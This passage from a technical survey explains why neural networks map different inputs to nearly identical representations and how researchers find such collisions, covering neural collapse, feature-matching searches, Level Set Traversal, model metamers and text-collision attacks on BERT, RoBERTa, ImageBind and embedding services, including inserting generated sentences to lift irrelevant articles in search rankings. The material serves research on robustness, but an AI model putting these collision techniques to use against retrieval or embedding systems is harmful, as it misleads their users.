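Dunbar and Aaronson conclude that the outputs for any fixed set of inputs approach independent normal random numbers as depth and width grow together. The width may have to grow exponentially with the depth, and the proof uses an approximation that ignores some small effects of finite width. The result also excludes inputs that are multiples of each other, since a tanh network without biases gives x and −x exactly opposite outputs. The most important limitation for near-collisions is that the inputs are fixed before the weights are drawn, so someone who sees the weights first may still be able to find two inputs that collide.

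*A computational no-coincidence principle* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) proposes the computational no-coincidence conjecture, which concerns a certain property that would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit. The conjecture says that there is a fast algorithm for checking explanations of this property. For every circuit with the property, the algorithm accepts some short explanation, but for 99% of random circuits it accepts none. Dunbar and Aaronson wanted a version of the conjecture for neural networks, and they needed random networks with nearly independent outputs so that such a property would be a rare coincidence.

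### Why a classifier can leave evidence unused

Training changes the random initial weights to reduce a loss, which for classifiers is usually cross-entropy. For one image, the cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Suppose a network recognises dogs by their fur alone and gives the correct label a probability of 0.99. Its loss is about 0.01, so learning to use the shape of the head as well could lower it by no more than that.

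Jacobsen and colleagues express this argument in terms of mutual information, I(y; z), which measures how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about the label y. With ten equally common digits, the label carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits of information. Training with cross-entropy increases the information that the logits carry about the label, but never beyond this limit. If one feature of the image already supplies all 3.32 bits, a second feature adds nothing, even if it could identify the digit by itself.

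A network that ignores the second feature does well as long as both features agree. It fails when someone changes only the ignored feature. Cross-entropy doesn't penalise the use of extra evidence, so the argument doesn't prove that a network must ignore anything. The argument also applies to any other loss that is lowest when the output matches the label.

Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with the task of telling which of two spheres a point lies on, one of radius 1 and one of radius 10, in a space with many dimensions. They built a classifier that measures a point's distance from the centre but leaves out the last coordinate. It was perfectly accurate on random test points, because one coordinate out of many hardly affects the distance. But changing the last coordinate of a point on the inner sphere from 0 to √99 (about 9.95) moves the point to the outer sphere without changing the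 classifier's output.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how training can lead a network to rely on features that match the label in most training examples but not all, such as a typical background. Once the network fits most examples with such a feature, the loss on them flattens out, and little gradient remains to make it learn the features that define the class. The network may then memorise the remaining examples.

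### Swapping an image's content while keeping its logits

An ordinary classifier discards information layer by layer, which makes it hard to see what it has ignored. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a network that discards nothing until the end, because every step before then can be undone. One such step splits the activations into two halves, a and b, and replaces b with b + g(a), where g is a small neural network. Since a is unchanged, we can compute g(a) again and subtract it to recover b.

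The whole network F turns an image of d values into another list of d values. For C classes, the first C values are the logits, or class variables, written s. The classifier ignores the other d − C values, which are called nuisance variables and written n. A network that sorts 784-pixel images into ten digits would have ten class variables and 774 nuisance variables. The design loses little accuracy. On ImageNet, its top choice was wrong for 29.5% of validation images, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for the larger ResNet-50.

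Because F is invertible, making a collision takes three steps:

1. Run image A through the network and keep its class variables, s(A).
2. Run image B through the network and keep its nuisance variables, n(B).
3. Run the network backwards on the combined list to get a new image, x = F⁻¹(s(A), n(B)).

The new image has exactly the same logits as A. Collisions must exist when a network has fewer logits than pixels, but this doesn't tell us what the colliding images look like. In the experiments on MNIST and ImageNet, the new images mostly looked like B, sometimes with coloured artefacts. The part of the representation that the classifier ignored therefore contained most of what a person sees. Jacobsen and colleagues also produced approximate collisions of this kind in ResNet-152, an ordinary network, so the problem does not depend on invertibility.

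They then trained a separate classifier on only the ignored (nuisance) variables to measure how much these reveal about the label. On MNIST its test error was 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% from the network's own logits. The network had thus left unused a second set of evidence that was enough to identify the digit almost every time, as the information argument allows.

### A loss that penalises unused evidence

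To remove this second set of evidence, Jacobsen and colleagues changed the loss. The separate classifier, D, learns to predict the label from the nuisance variables, while the main network learns to predict the label from its logits and to make D fail. For an image with correct label y, the main part of the new loss is

−ln p(y | s) + ln D(y | n).

The main network minimises this sum, and D maximises it. A further term encourages the nuisance variables to behave like independent normal random numbers.

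Jacobsen and colleagues prove that if the nuisance variables end up with no information about the label, the logits keep all the label information that remains in an image after certain changes to the data. The changes must not add label information to the nuisance variables, and knowing the nuisance variables must not make the logits more informative about the label.

On MNIST, the new loss left the main test error almost unchanged at 0.38%, while the error of the separate classifier rose from 0.34% to 27.7%. Swapping nuisance variables now changed the style of a digit but not which digit it was. The nuisance variables still contained substantial information about the digit, since the separate classifier was right for 72% of the images, compared with about 10% for guessing. The theorem's condition was therefore not met, although the visible collisions between different digits had largely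 gone.

Two further tests added an easy clue to MNIST. In one, an extra pixel on the left edge of each training image gave away the digit by its position, and the test images had no such pixel. In the other, each digit had its own type of background texture in training, but the test images paired digits and textures at random. All the networks had errors of less than 1% on images that included the training clue. Their errors on the changed test images were:

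| Network and loss | Extra pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

These results support the claim that cross-entropy lets a network ignore the digit when an easier clue is available. They also show that the new loss only partly fixes this. Jacobsen and colleagues report a headline improvement of up to 38 percentage points, but this compares the new loss in an invertible network with cross-entropy in a ResNet. When both losses were used in the invertible network, the new loss lowered the error by about 22 points in the pixel test and 14 in the texture test.

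### Neural collapse

Some near-collisions are exactly what training is meant to produce. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a classifier has fitted essentially all its training labels. They trained three families of image classifiers on seven datasets and tracked the activations just before the logits, known as features. Four changes occurred together, which they named neural collapse:

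- The features of training images from the same class shrink towards their average, the class mean.
- The class means become equally long and equally far apart, measured from the average of all the features. With C classes, the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1), or about −0.11 for ten classes.
- The weights that compute each class's logit line up with that class's mean.
- The classifier comes to choose whichever class mean is nearest to an image's features.

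In a random ReLU network, depth brings all inputs together. After neural collapse, training inputs of the same class are close together, and the classes are equally spaced and as far apart as that spacing allows. For example, all the training photos of dogs nearly collide in the last layer, far from any training photo of a goose. The differences lost between dog photos don't matter if the only task is to name the class.

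Theory suggests a reason for this arrangement. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) describes neural collapse as provably optimal for standard supervised losses. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that such proofs use idealised models in which the collapse is complete, whereas features in real networks draw closer together without fully merging. A related pattern appears in language models, where the "class" is the next token (a word or part of a word). *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) measured hundreds of language models and found more collapse in larger models and after longer training. The models with more collapse also tended to predict new text better.

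The benefits for image classifiers are less certain. In Papyan and colleagues' experiments, continued training raised test accuracy in 18 of 21 combinations of network and dataset, typically by about a third of a percentage point. It fell in the other three, by as much as 2.7 points for one ImageNet network. The smallest change to an image needed to flip its label also tended to grow. These gains appeared alongside neural collapse, but the collapse may not have caused them. *Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning* (2023) calls the value of training beyond zero error "hotly debated".

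### When compression becomes harmful

Whether compression is harmful depends on how people use the features. If the features of a terrier image and a poodle image nearly collide, someone who later uses those features to tell breeds apart may fail, because training on the label "dog" did not require the network to keep the differences between them.

Compression can also cause harm when an input belongs to none of the classes. Papyan and colleagues measured the collapse on training images, which tells us little about where the features of an unfamiliar image will fall. Some systems detect unfamiliar inputs by checking whether their features are far from those of the training data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that this check fails if the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, which is called feature collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic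 Uncertainty* (2022) compared networks on a simple two-class problem and found that feature collapse could occur without any difference in test accuracy, so ordinary tests may not reveal it.

Recent work links this problem to neural collapse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites evidence that features close to neural collapse make unfamiliar inputs harder to separate from familiar ones, and that rescaling all features to the same length only partly helps. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that the compression that helps classification also hides simple geometric differences, so a detector can miss unfamiliar inputs that should be easy to spot.

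One proposed remedy limits how much a network may shrink or stretch distances. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) describes a condition with two positive constants, L₁ and L₂:

L₁ × distance between inputs ≤ distance between features ≤ L₂ × distance between inputs.

The upper limit prevents a tiny change to the input from causing a large change in the features, and the lower limit prevents different inputs from sharing features. Lowering the upper limit alone can make feature collapse worse, because it brings all features closer together.

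The lower limit cannot hold for every pair of possible images if the network has fewer features than pixels, since such a network must have exact collisions. At best, it can hold for images that resemble the training data. A strict lower limit based on pixel distance would also keep two photos of dogs apart. A distance that followed the correct labels would avoid this, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that it would be as hard to build as the classifier itself.

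## How are near-colliding inputs found?

A network with fewer features than pixels must give some pairs of different images the same features, but this fact doesn't show how to find such a pair. Researchers usually pick a target input, start from a different input, and change it step by step until its activations match the target's. They do this with gradient descent, as in training, but adjust the input and keep the weights fixed.

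### Matching the activations of a target

Let φ(x) be the list of activations at a chosen layer for an input x. With a target t and a starting input s, the search tries to minimise

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + λ‖x − s‖²,

where ‖ ‖ stands for straight-line length. The first term pulls the activations towards the target's. The second is a penalty that keeps x near its starting point, and λ sets the balance between the two.

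The method goes back to *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* by Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), first posted in November 2015. Instead of using a penalty, they allowed each pixel value to change by at most δ. According to *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), researchers had shown before deep networks that adding noise could give any two images nearly identical descriptions under SIFT, a hand-designed method of describing images.

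This search is more demanding than an ordinary attack such as the gradient-sign attack, which only has to raise one number, the loss. Sabour and colleagues had to match 4,096 numbers at once in the last layer before the logits of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. If the search works, x is an adversarial example relative to s and a near-collision with t, like the altered dog photo in the linear example.

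One experiment ran the search on 100 random pairs of photos, with δ set to 10 of the 255 brightness steps. CaffeNet never gave the altered photo its original label, and it gave the target's label in 95% of cases, although the search did not use labels. Several other networks gave the target's label in 97 to 100% of cases.

A shared label is weak evidence of a collision, so the researchers also compared activations. In 71% of the pairs, the altered photo and the target had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images of the target's class, and in 95% they shared at least two. The activations of ordinary adversarial examples, which are made only to change the label, did not resemble those of natural images in this way.

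### What changes with the layer, the start and the distance

Activations in later layers are easier to match. Sabour and colleagues measured how much of the original distance between two photos' activations remained after the search. In the last layer before the logits, 32% remained when δ was 5 brightness steps, 12% at 10 and 5% at 25. In the second convolutional layer, the corresponding figures were 79%, 66% and 45%. Early activations are more closely tied to the pixels. The number of activations doesn't alone determine how hard a layer is to match, since the search came closer to the target in the third convolutional layer than in a smaller layer before it.

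Near-colliding inputs can also be found in an untrained network. When the researchers gave CaffeNet random weights with an orthonormal structure, 34%, 12% and 5% of the distance remained in the last layer before the logits, almost the same as in the trained network. These figures are relative to the distance at the start, so the tendency of random ReLU networks to bring all inputs closer together doesn't explain them.

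They tested whether the linear explanation of adversarial examples also accounts for these images. They replaced the network with its linear approximation around the starting photo, solved the problem there, and ran the solution through the real network. At least 80% of the distance remained. The search therefore needs to recompute its gradients as it goes, and a single linear approximation is not enough to explain its success.

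The method does not always work. With handwritten digits and small photos, the researchers sometimes had to loosen the limit until traces of the target became visible. On a CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, the search in the last layer before the logits often stopped far from the target.

The starting point determines what the final image looks like. A search that starts from a photo and stays close to it produces an image that looks like that photo. A search that starts from noise can end with an image that still looks like noise, which is how researchers make model metamers. If the search starts from the target, the activations already match, so the search has to change the image without changing the activations. Null-space search and the search for the corners of ReLU polytopes work this way.

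The starting point also affects what we can conclude. A tightly limited search relies on the network's sensitivity, because it succeeds only when a small change to the pixels moves the activations a long way. It shows that an image that looks like a dog can have the activations of a goose. The original dog and goose photos still have different activations, so the search does not show that the network ignores the visible differences between them. A null-space collision does show that the network ignores a visible difference, because the change has no effect on the activations.

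Whether two inputs nearly collide also depends on how distance is measured. Many systems compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which ignores their lengths. The embeddings (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine similarity of 1 but are about 2.2 apart in a straight line, so they collide in a system that uses only cosine similarity but not in one that uses straight-line distance.

### Any photo to any embedding

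Salman and colleagues applied the search to vision transformers in early 2024. They left out both the penalty and the pixel limit and minimised

L(x) = ½‖f(x) − f(t)‖²,

where f(x) is the embedding of the image. The gradient of this loss is Jᵀ(f(x) − f(t)). Here J is the Jacobian, a table that gives the slope of every number in the embedding with respect to every pixel value. For ImageBind it has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns.

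This formula helps explain why the images changed so little even though the search didn't limit the change. Near any one image, changes along at least 150,528 − 1,024 = 149,504 dimensions have no effect on the embedding, to a first approximation. The gradient is perpendicular to all of these dimensions, so each step of gradient descent changes the image only in directions that affect the embedding. Salman and colleagues found that the embedding changed about 100 times as fast along the directions their search took as along random directions, and about 10,000 times as fast as along directions in the local null space. A search took between 3,000 and 25,000 steps, depending on the step size.

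This procedure produces both kinds of mismatched pair. For pairs that look identical, the researchers altered cat images to match the embeddings of a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra. For pairs that embed alike, they altered photos of a church, golf carts, a flower pot, a cauliflower and a strawberry to match the embedding of one photo of a boy with a fish. The method also worked from random starting images and on other vision transformers, including BEiT and Swin.

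Later in 2024, Salman, Shams and Liu used text as the target in *Unaligning Everything*. ImageBind also embeds text, so the same search can give a photo the embedding of any chosen phrase. They matched ImageNet photos to 992 toxic comments of one to three tokens and reported success every time. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.09 for the one-token comments and 0.03 for the three-token ones.

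Their definition of success was fairly weak. They counted a match if ImageBind picked the intended comment over the other candidates, which doesn't require the two embeddings to be very close. Random noise also changed the labels of the altered photos much more easily than those of ordinary photos, and the researchers used this difference to detect the altered ones.

### Level Set Traversal, step by step

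The searches so far end with a pair of inputs, but they don't tell us whether the network treats everything between the two alike. Balasubramanian and colleagues designed Level Set Traversal to find a whole path. Their example of a goose that turns into a Scottish terrier came from this algorithm. It starts at a source image with label y, the goose, and moves towards a target image t, the terrier, while it holds the confidence in "goose" nearly constant. At each step, with x as the current image, the algorithm does the following:

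1. It computes the difference Δ = t − x, which points straight at the target image.
2. It computes g, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the label y. A small move along g lowers the confidence in "goose", and a small move perpendicular to g leaves it almost unchanged.
3. It removes the part of Δ that lies along g, which leaves Δ⊥ = Δ − (g·Δ / ‖g‖²) g.
4. It moves x by 1% of Δ⊥.
5. It adds a correction of at most 0.002 per pixel value in the direction opposite to g, which raises the confidence slightly.
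6. If the confidence is now more than 0.2 below that of the source image, it stops and returns the previous image. Otherwise it continues, for up to 400 steps in the ImageNet experiments.

For example, suppose an image has two pixel values, with Δ = (3, 4) and g = (0, 2). Then g·Δ is 8 and ‖g‖² is 4, so step 3 subtracts 2g = (0, 4) and leaves (3, 0). The image moves by (0.03, 0), which is as directly towards the target as it can go without changing the confidence.

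The correction in step 5 is needed because real networks are curved, so even a small perpendicular step can lower the confidence. When the researchers left it out, the typical difference per pixel value between the final image and the target rose from 0.008 to 0.093, and the two images looked clearly different. A correction one tenth the usual size was enough to restore the result.

Removing the part of Δ along g, which keeps the confidence constant, hardly slows the algorithm's progress toward the terrier. Without this removal, each step would leave 99% of the remaining distance, so 100 steps would leave 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The measured difference per pixel value was 0.141 after 100 steps, 0.052 after 200 and 0.019 after 300, so each additional 100 steps also left about 37%. This is expected, because the algorithm gives up only one direction out of 150,528 at each step.

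### What the traversal found

The researchers tested about 1,000 ImageNet photos, each with five random targets from other classes. They used ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two architectures, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S (a vision transformer). Adversarial training uses inputs altered to raise the network's error, and here it taught the networks to resist changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value.

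| Model | Training | Typical difference from target | Largest difference from target | Confidence in source image | Average confidence along straight path | Average confidence in triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S | ordinary | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
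| DeiT-S | adversarial | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The differences are per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, and the confidence is always in the source's class. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the final image typically differs from the target by two brightness steps out of 255 per pixel value, and by at most about 12.

Because the difference is so small, the final image is an adversarial example of the terrier photo, much like one that a standard targeted attack could produce. The new finding concerns the images on the straight line between the goose and the final image. The researchers blended each source with its final image in every proportion, and the ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 0.96 confidence in the source's class along these lines. They then did the same for 1,000 standard targeted attacks. The network had high confidence in the same class at both ends of each line, but its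 median confidence in that class fell almost to zero in between.

The calculation above makes the straight paths somewhat less surprising. The algorithm loses almost none of its progress to the constraint, so its own path must already be nearly straight. It is still notable that the small corrections it accumulates also work when scaled in proportion to each blend.

The researchers infer from these paths that the region of high confidence is star-like, meaning it has a centre from which the straight line to every other point stays inside the region. The source photo is the centre, and an arm extends to a near-copy of each target they tried. They suggest that there may be as many arms as there are images in all the other classes. Their tests show that the arms they traced exist, but not that every image in the region lies on one. If there are that many arms, training the network to separate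 a few pairs of classes won't fix the problem, because the arms reach towards every other class.

The arms of the ordinary ResNet-50 seem to be thin. Confidence drops quickly if the line continues even slightly past the final image. To examine the space between arms, the researchers measured confidence at 66 evenly spaced points in the triangle formed by a source photo and two of its final images. The average was only 0.56, so many points between two arms fall outside the region.

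The adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a higher average in the triangle, 0.83, even though it was less confident in the source photos. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes a network insensitive to changes far larger than the ones it trained on. Part of the gap may arise because this model's final images were further from their targets than the ordinary ResNet-50's. Stopping the ordinary model after 200 steps, at a typical difference of 0.052 from the target, raised its triangle average to 0.70. Its images were then further from their targets on average than the adversarially trained model's, but its triangle average was still well below 0.83, so distance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In DeiT-S, however, adversarial training lowered the average from 0.68 to 0.59, and the final images contained visible traces of the source.

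Level Set Traversal matches less of the output than Sabour and colleagues' search, because it holds only one class's confidence steady. If two images both get 0.99 for "goose", the other 999 probabilities add up to 0.01 for each image, so their probabilities nearly agree. Their logits and features can still differ substantially.

### Why text is harder

Gradient descent works on images because a pixel value can change by a tiny amount. A language model reads tokens, and no token is halfway between "dog" and "car". A gradient can be computed for each token's embedding, but a small step along it gives a vector that isn't the embedding of any token. *TIGER* (2026), a study of how to reconstruct private training data, points out that such vectors must be converted back into valid tokens, and that the number of possible texts grows with the size of the vocabulary and the length of the text. With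 a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10^89 different texts of 20 tokens.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, a software framework that brings many text-search methods together, sort these methods into three families:

- Gradient-guided swaps use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would help most. If g is the gradient of the score at one position, replacing a token with embedding e by one with embedding e′ changes the score by roughly (e′ − e)·g. The search then tests the most promising swaps on the real model.
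- Continuous relaxation lets each position hold a blend of tokens, improves the blend by gradient steps, and converts the result back into real tokens.
- Query-only methods propose changes and keep those that improve the score, without using the target model's gradients.

### Relaxing words and turning them back

Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, used continuous relaxation to find texts that a model judges similar to a given text although they mean something else. For each position in the new text, they keep a list z of scores, one for every word in the vocabulary, and turn it into a "soft word":

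soft word = softmax(z / τ).

The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The model then receives the average of all the word embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. If "dog" and "car" each have a probability of 0.5, the model receives the point halfway between their embeddings. The temperature τ controls how concentrated the probabilities are, and as τ approaches zero, the average approaches the embedding of a single real word.

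Since everything is now continuous, gradient steps on z can raise the similarity score. The search then picks real words from left to right. At each position, it tries the words with the highest scores in z, combining each with the real words already chosen and the soft words still to come. It keeps several of the best partial texts at a time, a technique called beam search. It then softens the finished text slightly and repeats the process until the similarity score stops improving.

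This usually produces nonsense, so Song and colleagues also looked for more natural text by maximising

(1 − β) × similarity + β × log P(text),

where P is the probability that a separate language model gives to the text. In one version, they add a fluency term to the search over soft words. In the other, the language model writes the text one word at a time, and a few gradient steps nudge each choice towards words that raise the similarity.

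They tested these methods on BERT and RoBERTa, two leading language models at the time, adapted to four tasks. They used gradient-guided swaps as a baseline. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached each goal.

| Task and goal | Word swaps | Soft words | Soft words with fluency term | Written by language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft sentence pairs: judged a paraphrase | 67.3 | 97.8 | 81.0 | 98.6 |
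| Quora question pairs: judged a paraphrase | 54.8 | 97.3 | 91.1 | 88.8 |
| Document search: irrelevant article reaches top 10 | 0.0 | 49.9 | 20.6 | 12.3 |
| Document search: irrelevant article reaches top 100 | 16.5 | 86.7 | 69.7 | 60.6 |
| Chat reply: ranked first (simpler of two models) | 78.5 | 99.8 | 92.9 | 86.0 |
| News summary: ranked first | 67.9 | 99.4 | 90.7 | 30.4 |

For document search, the researchers inserted one generated sentence into articles that had ranked between 900th and 1,000th, and half of those articles reached the top ten. Requiring the generated text to be fluent usually made collisions harder to find. The effect was largest for news summaries, where the success rate fell from 99.4% to 30.4%.

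A high score in these tests does not always mean a near-collision. The simpler chat model's score is the dot product of two embeddings. This grows with the magnitude of the embeddings, so a generated reply can score higher than the true reply without having an embedding close to it. The generated replies averaged 23.8 on this score, compared with 17.1 for the true ones.

It is also unclear how unrelated the colliding texts were to the originals. Song and colleagues banned the original text's content words and the 500 to 2,000 other words that were most similar according to the model. They then checked the results with BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Average scores were negative for the generated texts and positive for the true answers. But one text that collided with a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer still contained the word "marijuana". BERTScore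 is also based on a neural network, so it can't replace human judgement.

### Text searches since 2025

Newer work targets models built mainly to produce embeddings for search. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) uses a language model to propose words and a beam search to keep the texts whose embeddings are closest, by cosine similarity, to a target embedding. It then refines the best candidates by paraphrasing. The aim is to recover the original text, so an unrelated text with the same embedding would count as a failure. But the method shows that a search for a matching embedding can work with fluent text throughout.

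Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2026), in *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)*, search for meaningless text whose embedding is close to that of a real query. The search starts with 64 colons separated by spaces. At each step it replaces one of the 64 pieces with another short string and keeps the change only if it increases the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. A rule prevents it from copying meaningful words from the query. After 50,000 proposed replacements, the text still looks like noise. For images, the search starts with a white canvas and changes one colour value at a time. The search uses no gradients and needs only the embeddings that the model returns.

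The matches are far from collisions by any strict tolerance. On a test that sorts requests by what the user wants, the noise and the real query had an average cosine similarity of 0.852 for BGE-base, one of three text-embedding models in the study. That is an angle of about 32 degrees, or a distance of 0.54 between embeddings of length 1. Even so, the noise led to the same top result as the real query 89.1% of the time, while random noise of the same form almost never did.

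Closeness explains only part of this. On the same test, the noise reached a higher cosine with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (0.914) but kept the top result less often (82.7% of cases). With Jina v5 Nano, the cosine was only 0.778, but the top result stayed the same in 90.1% of cases. Cosines are therefore not directly comparable across models. The number of similar candidates also matters. On NFCorpus, a document-search test, the noise for BGE-base had a cosine of 0.810 but kept the top document in only 30.3% of cases.

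### What access each method needs

The methods differ in how much of the model the searcher must be able to see.

| Method | What the searcher needs |
|---|---|
| Null-space search | The weights of the first layer |
| Matching activations (Sabour and colleagues, Salman and colleagues) | The target's activations, and gradients from the chosen layer back to the pixels |
| Level Set Traversal | Class probabilities, and gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels |
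| Soft words (Song and colleagues) | The word embeddings and gradients through the whole model, plus a language model for fluent text |
| Embedding-optimised noise (Gupta and colleagues) | Only the embeddings that the model returns, for up to 50,000 proposals per query |
| Mining | Only the outputs for inputs that already exist |

Someone who can't see inside a model can also run the search on a different model and hope the result carries over. Results are mixed. Sabour and colleagues found that 54% of their altered photos also fooled other networks, but usually not into giving the target's label. Inkawhich (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, matched the features of a target image to fool unseen networks and beat earlier competition winners by more than 30% on measures of targeted success. The choice of layer was important. For text, Song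 and colleagues found that 64.5% of their soft-word paraphrases carried over to a second BERT that differed only in its random seed, but none carried over to RoBERTa.

It may now be possible to find near-colliding inputs using only a model's outputs. The results of Gupta and colleagues support this, as does the work of Ben-Tov and Sharif, who successfully used a query-only method developed for chatbots against an embedding model that OpenAI offers only as a service. Keeping the weights secret therefore does not prevent this kind of search, though limiting the number of queries would slow it.

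### Searching and mining

Mining means running a collection of existing inputs through the model and looking for pairs with similar outputs, whereas all the searches above create new inputs. It needs no gradients, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the collection's size, and a million documents contain about 500 billion pairs.

A successful search proves that a near-collision exists for a particular target, even if nobody would ever come across the input by chance. Mining finds pairs that occur in real data, such as CLIP-blind pairs, which are ordinary photos that CLIP confuses. It can also estimate how often such pairs occur. A search may fail only because gradient descent got stuck or the limit on changes was too tight. If mining finds nothing, that result applies only to the pairs in the collection.

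A mined pair also needs to be checked, because the most common reason for two similar embeddings is that the inputs are similar. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) counts "semantic collisions" in collections of training text after exact copies have been removed. As the collection grows, the collision rate follows a predictable curve and then begins to rise exponentially. But most of these pairs are near-duplicates, such as two documents with the same meaning, so the model is right to place them close together.

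## How common are near-collisions in ordinarily trained image models?

Near-collisions could be common in three senses. A search might find one for almost any photo. The images that a network confidently assigns to one class might take up much of the space of possible images. Or ordinary photos might often collide with each other. None of these implies the others. For example, a search could succeed every time by producing images that look like noise, while no two photos in a large collection collide.

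### Model metamers

Searches that start from a photo, such as Level Set Traversal, succeed for most photos, but their results usually still look like photos. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from noise instead and tested whether people could recognise the results.

Vision scientists call two stimuli metamers if they differ physically but people can't tell them apart, such as two mixtures of light that appear the same colour. A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image does. Feather and colleagues made model metamers by starting from white noise and searching for an image whose activations matched those of a photo. They kept an image only if the network gave it the same class as the photo and the two sets of activations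 matched far more closely than those of random pairs of photos. The correlation between the two sets was typically close to 1.

About 20 people in each experiment then sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The researchers tested ten ordinarily trained networks, five trained on datasets larger than the usual ImageNet one. People could recognise metamers from early stages, which closely resembled the original photos. For metamers from the latest stages, people's accuracy fell almost to chance, although the networks still recognised these metamers as well as they recognised the photos. Many of these late-stage metamers looked like noise. Two speech-recognition networks gave the same result. Their late-stage metamers of clearly spoken words sounded like noise, and people could rarely pick the right word.

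Feather and colleagues tested several possible explanations. Training with class labels wasn't the cause, since four networks trained without labels had the same problem. Reliance on texture wasn't the cause either, because training on images with altered textures didn't help. Adding a preference for smooth images to the search made the metamers easier to recognise, but they were still much harder to recognise than photos. Changing the architecture of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, to blur its activations before each step that reduces their resolution helped at intermediate stages but made little difference at the last ones.

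Adversarial training made metamers from late network stages more recognisable to people, but many remained unrecognisable. Robustness itself didn't seem to explain the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, its correlation with how well people recognised the metamers was only 0.31, which was not statistically significant.

Other networks also failed to recognise most late-stage metamers made for an ordinary ResNet-50. In general, other networks recognised the same metamers that people did. Many of the differences that a network ignores are therefore specific to that network and not required by the task.

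In every ordinary network tested, these experiments found that photos nearly collide with images people can't recognise. They don't measure what share of a photo's metamers look like noise, because the search starts from noise and stops once the activations match. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that it may not sample all metamers evenly.

### Images that people can still recognise

If unrecognisable metamers come from the quirks of one network, an image that matches several networks at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by running a search for 40,000 steps and switching to the next network every ten steps. With a group of four convolutional networks, metamers generated from layers 80% of the way through the networks remained recognisable. Other networks classified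 late-stage metamers correctly about 42% of the time on average, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. Metamers from a group of four ordinary vision transformers looked neither natural nor recognisable.

Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with other networks, not people, though Feather and colleagues' results suggest that the two usually agree. An image that matches four networks has to satisfy far more constraints than one that matches a single network, so this method finds a more human-like subset of each network's metamers, which still include noise-like images.

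Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, used a different method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, to look for recognisable invariances. It searches for an image that differs as much as possible from a reference image at one stage of a network (the stretch) while keeping the activation of one later unit, such as the output for "cup", nearly the same (the squeeze). The search needs no gradients because it uses an evolutionary algorithm, which varies a list of 4,096 numbers, and a separate network turns each list into an image.

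On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, stretching the pixels produced images at an average distance of 271 from the reference. This is well above the median distance between ImageNet photos, and the largest possible distance between two images of that size is 388. The match covered only the target unit's activation, which fell by 34% on average, so it was much looser than for a metamer.

Stretching the pixels mostly changed an image's brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer changed its texture and colour, and stretching a late layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects. A good classifier should ignore many of these changes. In a test with 25 people and 12 categories, the ordinary ResNet-50's images were easiest to recognise when the stretch was at a late layer. The adversarially trained network's images were more recognisable overall, but they became less recognisable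 as the stretch moved to later layers.

These results are more favourable than those from metamers, partly because of the method. The image generator learned from natural images, so it is unlikely to produce noise even where noise would give nearly the same network output. The results show that people share some of the invariances of ordinary networks, but not that they share most of them.

*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) altered photos along directions taken from an early, a middle and a late layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and measured how large a change had to be before people noticed it. People were less sensitive to changes in the early-layer features than in the late-layer ones, which suggests that the network and human vision differ more in early processing. The metamer tests, by contrast, found the largest mismatch in late stages. Both results can be true because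 noticing a difference is a different task from naming an object. The network's early layers may respond to differences that people overlook, and its late layers may discard differences that people need to name an object.

### How much of image space does a class occupy?

A search that finds one noise-like "cat" doesn't tell us how many there are. Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call its perceptual manifold. For a class c and images with D pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

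PM = {x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9},

where p(c | x) is the confidence that the network gives to class c for the image x.

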